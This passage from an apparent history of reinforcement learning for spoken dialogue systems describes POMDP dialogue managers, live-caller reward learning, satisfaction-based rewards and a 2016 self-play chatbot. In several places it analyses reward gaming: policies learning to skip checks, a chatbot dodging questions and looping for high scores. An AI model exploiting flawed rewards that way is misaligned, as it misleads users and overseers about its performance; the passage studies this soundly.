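In 2007, Jason Williams and Steve Young tested the POMDP approach on a small simulated travel task, in which the user wanted a ticket between two of three cities. The full state included the user's goal, the user's last utterance and the history of the dialogue, which gave 1,944 states. The system earned 10 points for the right ticket, and lost 10 for the wrong one and 1 for each question. Williams and Young compared the POMDP policy with an MDP policy trained on the same reward and with three hand-written policies based on common commercial strategies. As recognition errors increased, all the policies did worse, but the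 POMDP policy's advantage grew.

This is good evidence that tracking probabilities helps if the probabilities are right. But like early policies trained on simulators, this one was tested on the same model used to train it. It therefore had exact probabilities for recognizer errors and user responses, which are not available for any system used by the public.

The Cambridge group used simulations to separate the benefit of tracking beliefs from the benefit of learning a policy. They compared a conventional hand-written dialogue manager, BUDS with a hand-written policy, and BUDS with a policy trained by natural actor-critic, running each for 5,000 simulated dialogues at each error rate. All three did equally well when errors were rare. With more errors, BUDS with the hand-written policy did better than the conventional manager, so belief tracking helped even without reinforcement learning.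 BUDS with the trained policy did better than both.

In February 2008, 36 recruits tested the HIS system by carrying out assigned tasks in noisy conditions. On average, about 25 percent of the system's interpretations of their speech were wrong. HIS had a higher success rate than both an MDP system and a version of HIS with a hand-written policy. This is stronger evidence than the simulations because real people were speaking, but they did not need the restaurants they asked about.

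### The Spoken Dialog Challenge

To test systems with people who did need the information, researchers used calls about Pittsburgh's buses. The city's Port Authority sent its evening and early-morning calls to Let's Go, an automated system that Carnegie Mellon had run since 2005. In 2010 the university let other laboratories' systems answer some of these calls. Black, Burger and colleagues (2011) reported the results in *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*.

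Four systems first took part in a controlled test. The callers, mostly dialogue researchers and few of whom knew Pittsburgh, looked for buses in assigned scenarios. One system, a graduate student's class project, had connection problems and did not go on to the live test. In July and August, the other three took turns answering the public's calls in two-day blocks. Each had 14 days, with the same mix of weekdays and weekends.

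Black and colleagues kept the systems anonymous, but Young and colleagues later identified SYS1 as hand-coded and SYS3 and SYS4 as POMDP systems.

| | SYS1 (hand-coded) | SYS3 (POMDP) | SYS4 (POMDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled test: calls | 91 | 75 | 83 |
| Controlled test: tasks completed | 64.9% | 89.4% | 74.6% |
| Controlled test: word error rate | 38.4% | 27.9% | 27.5% |
| Live test: calls in which someone spoke | 633 | 430 | 670 |
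| Live test: tasks completed | 60.3% | 64.6% | 71.9% |
| Live test: word error rate | 43.8% | 42.5% | 35.7% |
| Live test: turns per call | 16.2 | 9.6 | 11.0 |
| Live test: seconds per call | 111 | 80 | 126 |

All three systems did worse with the public, and their ranking changed. SYS3 had easily won the controlled test, but its completion rate fell by 25 percentage points as recognition errors increased. SYS4 asked for one detail at a time, as ELVIS did when it led the conversation. Black and colleagues thought this probably helped SYS4's recognizer.

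In the live test, the POMDP system SYS4 beat both the hand-coded SYS1 and the other POMDP system, SYS3, by margins unlikely to be due to chance. SYS3 led SYS1 by only about four points, which could easily be chance, so it may not have been better than the hand-coded system.

Young and colleagues focused on how each system handled errors. SYS1 was slightly better when recognition was good, as they expected after its long development, but both POMDP systems did better when recognition was bad. This agrees with the simulations. Black and colleagues, who used the same data, stressed that the relationship between errors and success was very similar in all three systems. The Challenge can't show how much belief tracking contributed, because the systems also had different recognizers, prompts and ways of asking for details.

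The researchers checked the logs by hand to judge whether each call had succeeded. A call succeeded if the system gave a correct bus time or correctly said that there was no bus. They also accepted a stop within 15 minutes' walk and a time within an hour of the one requested, though some callers might have found this too lenient. A call without any information counted as a failure, even if the caller had hung up because the bus had arrived.

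Black and colleagues recognized that a yes-or-no measure of success was too crude. If somebody asks for a bus to the airport, "No" may be correct, but it's more helpful to add that one leaves from two blocks away. They suggested that success might need to be measured by degree, and warned that developers who use reinforcement learning need a precise definition of it.

Under the usual reward of 20 points for success minus 1 per turn, the two systems score almost the same in the live results. SYS3 averages 0.646 × 20 − 9.6 = 3.3 points, and SYS4 averages 0.719 × 20 − 11.0 = 3.4. SYS4 completed seven more tasks per 100 calls, but the penalty for its extra turns nearly cancels that gain, so the comparison depends heavily on the size of the penalty. The reward also ignores the 46 extra seconds that SYS4's calls took, because it counts only turns. A caller at a bus stop might reasonably prefer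 either the higher success rate or the shorter call.

### Objections from industry

By the time of the Challenge, people who knew commercial systems well had already criticized these methods. In *Automating spoken dialogue management design using machine learning*, Paek and Pieraccini (2008) questioned the methods' practical benefit to developers. Roberto Pieraccini had helped introduce the MDP approach a decade earlier. The main objections were developers' loss of control, the demands of training, and the difficulty of knowing what to reward.

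Control matters because a company may have rules that a system must never break. A bank, for example, can't accept a policy that only usually checks a caller's password before transferring money. Williams combined hand-written rules with learned choices. A conventional program, written by a designer, runs alongside the belief state and lists the permitted actions at each turn, and the learned policy chooses among them. The bank's program would leave "transfer money" off the list until the caller had given the right password, so training could never produce a policy that broke the rule.

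Williams used this design for a voice dialer, which connects callers to people they ask for by name. The policy's inputs included the belief in the most likely name, whether several people shared that name, and whether the system had already asked for confirmation. In experiments, the rules made training faster and more reliable because the system didn't try senseless actions. NJFun's designers had already fixed the obvious decisions by hand, and Williams combined this with belief tracking. The main disadvantage is that designers have to write the rules and may accidentally forbid the best action, as Young and colleagues pointed out.

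The objection about cost was harder to answer in 2008. Training took so many dialogues that developers needed a realistic user simulator, which was expensive to build. Gaussian-process learning later reduced the number of dialogues needed, and researchers released toolkits for non-specialists. Williams also argued that hand-written design has limits. A large commercial system might have 100 pages of flow charts covering about 1,000 situations, and no designer could keep track of ten times as many. Automating even a few percent more calls would be worth a significant amount of money.

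*Online reinforcement learning for spoken dialogue systems* (Putois, Laroche and Bretier, 2010) described a commercial success, a deployed system that learned while in use. Reinforcement learning was built into the graphical tool that developers used to design dialogues, which also displayed call logs and performance figures. But this didn't lead to wide adoption. According to *From research to industry*, an article from the telecommunications company Orange, developers cared more about robust, readable and maintainable code than about performance. They continued to prefer simple systems, even though reinforcement learning had been able to halve the number of failed dialogues.

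Williams conceded that researchers didn't have a good understanding of how to set rewards, and that in practice they tried different values until training produced a reasonable policy. This weakens the claim that the reward is an objective measure of quality, because designers who adjust the reward until they like the resulting behavior are using their own judgment as the standard. Williams suggested using inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from existing hand-designed systems. That would replace some of the guesswork, but the reward would still reflect what designers had thought callers wanted.

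## Learning the reward from live callers

In 2011 the Cambridge group began training policies on live callers, without a user simulator. This was practical because Gaussian-process learning needed relatively few calls and callers had become cheap to recruit. The reward was hard to determine, however, because callers often reported success when the system had not completed their assigned task, and real customers have no assigned task to check their answers against.

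### Paying people to call

*Real user evaluation of spoken dialogue systems using Amazon Mechanical Turk*, by Jurčíček, Keizer and colleagues, describes how the researchers recruited callers through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They first had people talk to the system through a web browser, but some internet providers blocked the connection, headsets caused trouble, and most callers spoke little English. A toll-free American telephone number worked better and brought in about 120 calls a day. Each caller read a randomly generated task, such as finding a cheap Chinese restaurant. At the end of the call, the system gave the caller a code that unlocked the feedback form. Callers earned $0.20 per call, compared with $0.80 for people recruited in Cambridge.

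To find out whether such callers gave reliable results, the researchers had them test three versions of the HIS system. They compared callers' reports of success with two automatic checks. The first measured whether the system had fulfilled the assigned task. The second used a transcript to identify what the caller had actually requested, so it did not penalize the system when a caller forgot part of the task.

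| Version of HIS | Caller reported success | Assigned task met | Caller's actual requests met |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the recognizer's guesses, template wording | 64.3% | 28.8% | 44.8% |
| Top guess only, template wording | 67.4% | 36.7% | 51.5% |
| All guesses, wording learned by reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 37.7% | 55.9% |

For the first version, callers' forgetfulness accounts for about 16 points of the gap between reported success and success on the assigned task. The other 20 or so points come mostly from callers who reported success without getting everything they had asked for. In the 30 calls the researchers inspected, every reported failure was real, but many calls reported as successes had failed.

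The version with learned wording met callers' requests most often but had the lowest reported success, as was also the case in the Cambridge trial. Its lower ratings could be due to chance, but the ratings did not reflect a real improvement of 11 points over the first version, which suggests that they may be a poor reward.

### Learning from a keypress

Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues, in *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, based the reward on callers' own reports of success. Over 24 days, 252 people made 2,960 calls to the HIS dialogue system about Cambridge restaurants, pubs and bars. At the end of each call, they pressed 1 if they believed they had completed the task and 0 if not. The reward was 20 points for a 1 or no points for a 0, minus the number of turns. The system started with a random policy and updated it after every call.

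To spare the callers, the program chose actions by the same kind of random draw as the robot in the Japanese shopping mall, so it rarely took a clearly bad one. Ordinary exploration sometimes picks an action completely at random, even one that has already proved bad.

After 680 calls, callers reported success about as often as with a policy trained on the group's simulator, which had taken several person-years to build. Learning was this fast partly because the policy used only four features to choose among 11 general actions.

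With further training, reported success rose and fell in a pattern that repeated about every 1,500 calls, though the data cover only about two repetitions, so it may not be a true cycle. From roughly the 1,500th call, reported success also stopped tracking the share of tasks the system completed. Speech recognition was worse in the later calls, which explains some of the fall in success but not the mismatch between the two measures.

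### How often callers and the task disagreed

Gašić and colleagues compared callers' reports with the assigned tasks for three policies:

| | Random policy | Policy during live training | Simulator-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 114 | 2,960 | 466 |
| Caller reported success | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| System completed the assigned task | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Reported success when task was complete | 80% | 94% | 94% |
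| Reported success when task was incomplete | 26% | 57% | 68% |

During live training, callers' reports did not match the task outcome in about 30 percent of calls, nearly always because a caller reported success on an incomplete task. Callers were better at spotting the random policy's failures. Gašić and colleagues suggested that failure is easier to recognize when a system behaves irrationally than when it behaves sensibly. If so, callers' reports become less informative as the policy improves.

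With the simulator-trained policy, completing the task raises the chance of the 20-point reward from 68 to 94 percent, which adds only about 5 points to the expected reward, while each extra question subtracts 1 point. If these rates held for every call, a question would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of completing the task by about 19 percentage points, compared with 5 if the reward depended on actual task completion. Training on callers' reports should therefore produce a system that asks too few questions.

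The assigned task is also an imperfect standard. In *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation*, Su, Gašić and Young (2018) gave the example of a caller who forgot to ask for a restaurant's phone number. The call counted as a failure even though the system had answered everything the caller asked. They also suggested that paid callers may worry that reporting failure will affect their pay, and that real users may report success out of politeness.

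In simulation, giving the learner a wrong reward 30 percent of the time did much more damage than recognition errors of up to 50 percent. Gašić and colleagues then retrained policies on 1,952 of the recorded calls. A policy trained only on the 1,362 calls in which the report and the task agreed did better than one trained on all of them. However, they tested the policies on simulated users, where success depends on whether the system meets a preset goal. This is close to the check they had used to filter the calls, so the test somewhat favored the filtered data.

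### Using only the calls where both agreed

The group applied this filter to live training in *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* (Gašić, Breslin and colleagues, 2013). They trained the BUDS system, whose policy used 129 features and 16 actions. Callers again reported success or failure, but a call counted towards training only if the report matched the assigned task. Of the first 1,274 calls, 1,081 passed. Learning was now smooth, and a policy trained on 1,000 calls did better with new callers than two policies trained on the simulator.

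| Training | Test calls | Success | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 live calls | 410 | 96.8% | 13.4 |
| 10,000 simulated calls | 400 | 93.5% | 12.5 |
| 100,000 simulated calls | 397 | 91.2% | 11.6 |

This is fairly good evidence that live callers were better training partners than the simulator. The live-trained policy beat the better simulator-trained policy by a modest 3.3 points, but chance alone would rarely produce that lead. (Young's later talk, *Open Domain Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, compared the live policy only with the weaker one, which makes the lead look larger.) The policy with more simulated training did slightly worse with people, perhaps because it had adapted to quirks of the simulator, although this difference could be chance. The success rates are based on callers' ratings, so they are more useful for comparing policies than for estimating how many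 tasks the system completed.

The filter wastes calls, and it works only when researchers have assigned the task. Su, Gašić and Young instead trained a neural network to recognize success, using simulated calls, where the caller's goal is known. Policies trained on its predictions did as well as those trained with the filter. But this method needs a simulator again, and simulated failures are a poor guide to real ones. Most simulated users who failed kept going until the 30-turn limit, while real callers hung up when they lost patience.

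### A reward model that asks when it is unsure

In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) instead trained the reward model on live callers, at the same time as the policy. Their system gave information about roughly 150 Cambridge restaurants. It asked callers whether they had found everything they were looking for, but only when the reward model could not predict the answer confidently.

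The reward model needs a description of each call that has a fixed size, although some calls last three turns and others 30. The system first describes each turn with 74 numbers, which cover the caller's most likely intention, a summary of the belief state, the type of action the system took, and the turn number. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries information along, goes through the turns forwards and backwards and produces 64 numbers for each. The average over all T turns is the call's embedding:

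d = (1/T) Σ hₜ

where hₜ is the list of 64 numbers for turn t. To train this network, the researchers attached a second one that tried to reconstruct the original 74 numbers for every turn from d alone, and they adjusted both to reduce the error. The embedding therefore has to preserve the main features of the call. Nobody has to label calls as successes or failures for this step, but it did require 8,565 recorded calls from earlier trials of restaurant systems. A developer starting in a new field would have to collect something similar.

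Next, a Gaussian-process classifier estimates the chance that the caller would report success. It assumes that calls with similar embeddings tend to get similar reports, and measures the similarity of two calls with a kernel:

k(d, d′) = s² · e^(−‖d − d′‖² / 2l²) + σₙ²

‖d − d′‖ is the distance between the two embeddings, l sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, and s² sets the overall scale. The last term, σₙ², allows for noise in the reports. Without it, the classifier would try to explain every careless keypress as a real difference between calls. From the reports so far, the classifier computes a score μ for the new call and a variance σ², which is large if few similar calls have reports. The probability of success is

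P(success) = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

where Φ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with Φ(0) = 0.5. Suppose that μ is 1.5. If the classifier has reports for many similar calls and σ² is 0.25, the probability is 91 percent. If the call is unusual and σ² is 4, the same score gives only 75 percent.

The system asks the caller for feedback if this probability lies between 1 − λ and λ. At first λ is 1, so the system always asks. Over the first 50 calls λ falls to 0.85, after which it asks only when the probability is between 15 and 85 percent. In the example, the system would ask about the unusual call but not about the familiar one.

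If the system asks the caller, the answer determines the reward and becomes a new training example for the classifier. Otherwise, the classifier's prediction determines the reward. Either way, the usual reward formula applies, and Gaussian-process learning updates the policy before the next call.

### Fewer questions and slightly better policies

Su and colleagues trained three policies in this way, for 850 calls each. The reward models requested feedback after 454 of the 2,550 calls, or 18 percent, while training directly on callers' reports uses an answer from every call. The comparison with other rewards used the share of callers who reported success:

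| Source of the reward | Calls 400–500 | Calls 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| Report, only if it matched the task | 85.0% | |
| Predictor trained on simulated calls | 89.0% | |
| Caller's report after every call | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Reward model that asks when unsure | 91.7% | 90.9% |

The last three methods performed about equally between calls 400 and 500. After that, the reward model had a statistically significant lead over callers' raw reports. Su and colleagues thought this was probably because the model allowed for noise. That is plausible, but with only three policies per method, differences between training runs could account for some of the gap. The reduction in questions to callers is the stronger result, since the policies were at least as good with less than a fifth of the feedback.

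The experiment did not test whether callers preferred fewer questions. The researchers still had ratings for the 2,096 calls in which the reward model did not trigger a request for one, and used them to check its predictions. The predictions matched the callers' reports about 95 percent of the time, but always predicting success would have matched them 90 percent of the time. The model recognized nearly all the reported successes but only 52 percent of the 204 reported failures. It gave the other failures, about 100 calls, the full 20 points.

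These mistakes are hard for the system to correct. It asks callers for feedback only when its prediction is uncertain, so it never asks about a failure that it confidently predicts to be a success. The noise term smooths out contradictory reports, but it doesn't correct biases that callers share. If nearly all callers are satisfied with an incomplete answer, the reward model will learn to count that answer as a success.

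Su and colleagues acknowledged that rewarding mainly task success might be too simple for many commercial uses. A caller who had to answer the same question three times before getting the right restaurant would still have reported finding the information.

### Experts' ratings as a reward

Researchers at Ulm University had been working on a measure that would penalize such a call. Interaction Quality is a score from 1 (extremely unsatisfied) to 5 (satisfied) that experts give after reviewing a recorded call. Experts' ratings are more consistent than callers' own, which vary widely. In *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction*, Schmitt, Schatz and Minker predicted the score at any point in a call from 52 automatically extracted features. On calls to Let's Go, the Pittsburgh bus information line, they correctly identified 61.6 percent of cases, averaged over the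 five scores, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, in *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*, turned such predictions into a reward in 2017:

R = 5 · (IQ − 1) − T

IQ is the predicted score at the end of the call and T is the number of turns. A call scored 5 earns 20 − T, the same as a success under the usual reward, and a call scored 1 earns −T, the same as a failure. The researchers trained the predictor on the median of three experts' scores for each turn of 200 Let's Go calls. Its 16 inputs include how often recognition failed and how often the system repeated a question. None of them depends on what the caller wanted, so developers can use the predictor for dialogues about restaurants or laptops without new labels. PARADISE had also predicted satisfaction, but with a linear formula fitted to callers'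 survey answers.

In one of the paper's examples, a caller asked for expensive European food. The system repeated its greeting, asked about the price range three times in a row, and finally recommended a café. The call took seven turns and counted as a success, so the usual reward would be 13. The predicted Interaction Quality was 1, which makes this reward −7.

The predictor had an average recall of 55 percent, against 69 percent for humans on the same task, and it was within one point of the experts' score 89 percent of the time. Ultes and colleagues thought one-point errors would have little impact. But one point of Interaction Quality is worth 5 points of reward, the same as five turns, so these errors matter if they favor particular actions.

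### Satisfaction against task success

In simulation, Ultes and colleagues trained policies for six tasks at three levels of recognition error. The policies trained on Interaction Quality had higher predicted quality in all 18 comparisons. This was expected, because the same predictor supplied both the reward and the test score, and simulated users can't report whether they were satisfied. Task success, which was independent of the predictor, was lower in 13 of the 18 comparisons, significantly so in four, and never significantly higher. The biggest loss was for Cambridge hotels with 15 percent errors, where predicted quality rose from 2.69 to 3.21 but success fell from 79 to 66 percent. A predictor without information about the caller's goal can't detect when an otherwise pleasant call is about the wrong hotel.

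The researchers then trained policies on paid callers to the Cambridge restaurant system, two for each of three rewards: task success with the 2013 filter, predicted Interaction Quality, and callers' own satisfaction on a six-point scale. All three rewards led to similar success rates. Callers were slightly more satisfied with the policies trained on Interaction Quality than with those trained on success, and slightly more satisfied still with those trained on callers' own ratings. With so few policies and such small differences, this ranking is uncertain. But the loss of task success seen in some simulations did not recur with people, and the policies trained on Interaction Quality repeated themselves less.

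Other work on this reward has mostly relied on simulated users. *On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning* (Ultes, Miehle and Minker, 2017) found that the satisfaction reward could match or beat a task-success reward. *User Satisfaction Reward Estimation Across Domains* (Ultes and Maier) reported that with a more accurate satisfaction predictor, predicted satisfaction was higher and task success was similar. Ultes and colleagues suggested combining success and satisfaction in one reward, which would address the hotel problem wherever the system can check success.

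### Compared with a language model's reward model

The system that Su and colleagues built meets the strict definition of RLHF, but it differs a good deal from the way developers usually train large language models:

| | Su and colleagues | Ultes and colleagues | Typical language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people judge | Whether a whole call succeeded | Quality after each turn, from 1 to 5 | Which of two answers is better |
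| Who judges | The caller | Three experts | Often paid annotators |
| When they judge | During training, after 18% of calls | Once, for 200 recorded calls | Usually in batches, before training |
| What the policy chooses | One of 20 general actions | One of 16 to 25 general actions | Every word of the answer |

Su and colleagues knew that people are better at comparing two things than at giving absolute scores, and cited a 2012 experiment in which users ranked pairs of dialogues. They rejected the method as too expensive for real applications. This was reasonable for telephone calls, because a caller would have to make two calls to compare them, whereas an annotator can read two short written answers in about a minute.

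Asking callers for feedback during training, instead of fitting a reward model once, lets the system learn how callers judge new behavior. If the policy's behavior changes, its calls will differ from earlier ones, the classifier's uncertainty will rise, and the system will ask callers about them. PARADISE functions had no such mechanism. Developers of language models can get a similar benefit by collecting new judgments between rounds of training.

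As with ELVIS, the small policy limited the harm a flawed reward could do. If the reward model missed half the failures, a Cambridge system might learn to stop checking details, but not to compose a persuasive wrong answer. A language model writes its own sentences, so it can learn many more ways to raise the score without helping the user.

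## Deep reinforcement learning for dialogue generation in 2016

The dialogue policies trained at AT&T and Cambridge chose from short lists of actions, and most served callers with a task to complete. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) applied reinforcement learning to a chatbot that had no task and wrote its replies word by word. Cobot had no task either, but people in its chat room could reward or punish it. Li and colleagues instead wrote a formula to score how good a reply was, and trained the chatbot on conversations between two copies of itself.

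### Why the replies were dull

The chatbot was a sequence-to-sequence network. The first half of such a network turns the preceding lines of a conversation into a list of numbers, and the second half uses those numbers to write a reply one word at a time. Developers usually train these networks on existing conversations, adjusting them to make the actual next line as probable as possible.

This training favors replies that fit almost anything. For *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), Li, Galley and colleagues trained a network on film subtitles. "I don't know" appeared in 0.45 percent of the sentences, a high rate for such varied text. It was also the network's most likely reply to "How old are you?", with an average log-probability of −0.79 (closer to zero is more likely), compared with −1.64 for "Twenty-five" and −1.71 for "Eight". Each age is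 a fairly unlikely reply because there are many possible ages.

Their remedy was to choose replies by mutual information, which measures how strongly a reply and a message are connected:

Score = log p(reply | message) − λ log p(reply)

The subtracted term penalizes replies that are common whatever the message, so "I don't know" loses much of its advantage. The value of λ sets the size of the penalty. One version of the method generated a long list of candidate replies and favored those that made it easiest for a second network to guess the message. This changed how the chatbot picked its replies but left the network's training unchanged.

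Conversations still stalled even when individual replies improved. When two copies of the mutual-information chatbot talked, one conversation ended with both repeating "See you later". In another, one copy kept saying that it didn't understand, and the other kept answering that the first was talking nonsense. Training on one line at a time doesn't discourage replies that leave the other speaker with nothing to say.

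### Three stages of training

Li and colleagues first used supervised learning to train a network on about 80 million examples from film subtitles, each pairing a line with the two lines before it. The subtitles don't identify the speakers, so some of these "replies" probably came from the same character as the line before, or from a different scene.

Next, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the network itself to generate replies with high mutual information. It generated candidate replies and received each one's mutual-information score as a reward. At first they applied this method only to the last words of a reply and used ordinary training for the rest, then gradually extended it to the whole reply. They added this stage because a network that nearly always produced "I don't know" would have had little variety to learn from.

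In the last stage, two copies of the network talked to each other. To find opening lines that could start a conversation, the researchers took 10 million subtitle lines and kept the 800,000 least likely to get the reply "I don't know what you are talking about". Conversations lasted two turns at first and later up to five. Longer ones would have taken too much computation, because the network generated five candidates at each turn, which allows 5⁵ = 3,125 different five-turn conversations from one opening line.

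In MDP terms, the state was the last two turns and the action was a complete reply. The researchers trained the policy with policy gradients, the family of methods the Cambridge group had used for BUDS. Training could therefore make a reply less likely because of what followed it in the simulated conversation. Policy gradients also let the researchers start from a network that already generated plausible sentences. Learning Q-values would have required the network's outputs to represent expected rewards, which are on a very different scale from word probabilities.

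### The reward formula

The reward for a reply had three parts. *Ease of answering* is high if the reply is unlikely to provoke a dull response. The researchers listed eight dull responses, such as "I have no idea", and calculated

r₁ = −(1/8) Σ (1/Nₛ) log p(s | a)

where a is the chatbot's reply, s is a dull response, Nₛ is the number of words in s, and the sum runs over the eight responses. The probabilities come from the network trained only on subtitles, so the policy couldn't raise its reward by changing them.

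*Information flow* penalizes speakers for repeating themselves. It compares the network's numerical representations, h and h′, of two consecutive turns by the same speaker:

r₂ = −log cos(h, h′)

If the representations point in the same direction, their cosine is 1 and the reward is 0. The reward rises as they become less similar.

*Semantic coherence* is the mutual-information part, which keeps replies grammatical and relevant:

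r₃ = (1/Nₐ) log p(a | q, p) + (1/N_q) log p_back(q | a)

Here p and q are the last two turns, and Nₐ and N_q are the numbers of words in a and q. The first term measures how likely the reply is given those two turns. The second uses a network trained in the opposite direction to measure how likely the previous turn is given the reply.

The full reward was 0.25r₁ + 0.25r₂ + 0.5r₃. The table illustrates this with invented scores for two possible replies after one speaker says "I have no idea" and the other asks "How old are you?"

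| | "I don't know." | "I'm 16. Why are you asking?" |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of a dull response | −1.5 | −3.0 |
| **Ease of answering** | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Similarity to speaker's last turn | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| **Information flow** | 0.11 | 1.20 |
| Log-probability of the reply, per word | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Log-probability of the question given the reply, per word | −3.5 | −1.2 |
| **Semantic coherence** | −4.3 | −2.8 |
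| **Total reward** | −1.75 | −0.35 |

Ordinary training uses only the reply's log-probability, so it would favor "I don't know". The full reward is 1.40 points higher for the other reply. Slightly more than half of that difference comes from semantic coherence, because a question about age is much easier to guess from "I'm 16" than from "I don't know".

Information flow is flawed because it grows without limit as the similarity approaches zero. In the example, a reply with a similarity of 0.01 would gain another 0.85 points, enough to offset a considerable loss of coherence. This may be one reason the trained chatbot sometimes changed to a less relevant topic. Li and colleagues attributed the problem to a trade-off in the reward between staying relevant and avoiding repetition.

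### Longer conversations and judges' preferences

Li and colleagues tested the chatbot by having two copies of it talk to each other, starting from 1,000 opening lines. They considered a conversation over when either copy gave a dull response or when two consecutive turns by the same copy shared more than 80 percent of their words. They also measured variety by dividing the number of different words and word pairs by the total number of words.

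| Training | Turns per simulated conversation | Different words | Different word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitles only | 2.68 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| With mutual information | 3.40 | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| With simulated conversations | 4.48 | 1.7% | 4.1% |

The increase in length is limited evidence of improvement because the rules for ending a conversation closely resemble two parts of the reward. Ease of answering discourages replies that lead to dull responses, and information flow discourages repetition. The longer conversations show that training improved what the reward measured, but not that people would have enjoyed them.

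The human evaluation is better evidence. Three paid judges assessed each item and could call it a tie.

| What judges compared | New chatbot better | Mutual-information chatbot better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of single replies (500 items) | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Ease of responding to single replies (500 items) | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Quality of five-turn conversations (200 items) | 72% | 12% | 16% |

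The new chatbot's four-point lead on the quality of single replies could be due to chance. Li and colleagues had expected little improvement there, because they had trained it for the long-term course of a conversation. Its lead on whole conversations is much too large to be chance, but the judges read conversations between two copies of the same chatbot, so the result mainly shows that the new one was better at talking to itself. The older chatbot might have done relatively better with people, who can revive a failing conversation by changing the subject.

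### Ending with a question

The trained chatbot tended to end its replies with a question. Four of its nine sample replies in the paper ended this way, compared with one of nine from the mutual-information chatbot. Some of these questions helped the conversation along, as in "I'm 16, why are you asking?" In other cases the chatbot asked a question to avoid answering one, as when it replied to "What's your full name?" with "What's yours?"

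The reward explains this habit, since a question usually makes a dull response less likely. In the invented example, if leaving out "Why are you asking?" lowered ease of answering from 3.0 to 2.0, the total reward would fall by 0.25 points. The formula doesn't penalize asking too many questions or failing to answer the other speaker's.

Li (2016), in *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, studied a question-answering bot that could ask its partner for help. In one version, the bot was penalized for each question and learned when asking was worthwhile. Li's dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), explains that the penalty was included because users would find a bot that constantly asked questions unfriendly.

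The chatbot still got into loops. In one, two copies of it kept asking each other's name and age, and each in turn claimed to be Daniel and twelve years old. The information-flow reward did not penalize this because it compares only consecutive turns by the same speaker, and each copy always said something different from its last turn. The length test would not have ended the conversation either, since neither copy gave a dull response. The researchers had capped the test at fewer than eight turns to limit such loops. Without the cap, this one could have continued indefinitely and received an excellent score.

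### Conversation length without a listener

When a chatbot talks with a person, the length of the conversation is some evidence of its quality, because people can leave. Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, had people chat with 12 chatbots and rate the conversations. People talked longer in the conversations they rated higher, and many left after expressing negative feelings. XiaoIce's designers relied on the same connection when they counted turns with users. Two copies of a chatbot don't leave out of boredom, so a long conversation between them shows only that it didn't meet the researchers' stopping conditions.

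Ghandeharioun and colleagues put such conversations to better use by estimating how people would rate a chatbot. They fitted a linear formula to people's ratings, much as PARADISE did, using measures such as sentiment, similarity of meaning and whether the chatbot asked questions. They then had each chatbot talk to itself 100 times, for ten turns each time, and applied the formula. The average scores had a correlation of more than 0.7 with people's ratings of the chatbots. This result is promising but imprecise, because with only 12 chatbots, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

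They also warned against simply using this score as a reward. A measure that ranks existing chatbots well may stop working once chatbots are trained to maximize it. For developers who wanted to train on the score, they suggested having the chatbot talk to a different chatbot or a fixed copy of itself, or adding a classifier to detect unrealistic conversations.

Li and colleagues trained the 2016 chatbot without human feedback. People had written the film dialogue, and the researchers chose the dull phrases and the weights in the reward formula, but the judges saw only the finished system. Li and colleagues acknowledged that a hand-written formula couldn't cover everything that makes a good conversation, and wrote that ideally the system would "receive real rewards from humans". Other researchers soon tried this with chatbots that learned from users' ratings. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep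 Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) derived rewards from recorded conversations with people and then tested the trained chatbots live.

### A question-answering bot with human teachers

Later in 2016, Li, Miller and colleagues did use human feedback, but on the narrower task of answering questions about films (*Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*). They first trained a bot on 1,000 questions with known answers. The bot then answered another 10,000 questions, and Mechanical Turk workers wrote comments on its answers. For instance, when the bot gave "fantasy" as the author of *Coraline*, a worker explained that this was a genre and suggested Henry Selick or Neil Gaiman.

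The bot could learn from this in two ways. In reward-based imitation, a correct answer received a reward of 1, and the bot trained only on rewarded answers. The rewards came from the researchers' answer key, not the workers' opinions. In forward prediction, the bot learned to predict the worker's comment from the question and its own answer. To predict "No, it was Neil Gaiman", it has to learn something about who wrote *Coraline*, so the comment can teach it even without a numerical reward.

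The original bot answered 33.3 percent of test questions correctly. Rewarding all its correct answers to the new questions raised this to 37.5 percent. Forward prediction, combined with continued training on the original 1,000 answers, raised it to 43.1 percent without any new rewards. Adding the rewards raised it by only one more point. Comments were probably more useful than rewards because they could supply the right answer when the bot was wrong, while a reward could only confirm an answer it had already found. In tests with automatically written comments, the bot learned much more from comments that gave the correct answer than from a simple "right" or "wrong".

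The demonstration succeeded, but the method was an inefficient way to teach the bot. The workers had seen the correct answers before writing their comments, so the researchers could have trained the bot on those answers directly. Training on the answers to 5,000 questions gave an accuracy of 42.9 percent, about the same as training on 1,000 answers plus 10,000 comments. The method would be more valuable if users corrected a bot unprompted, but they often wouldn't know the right answer.

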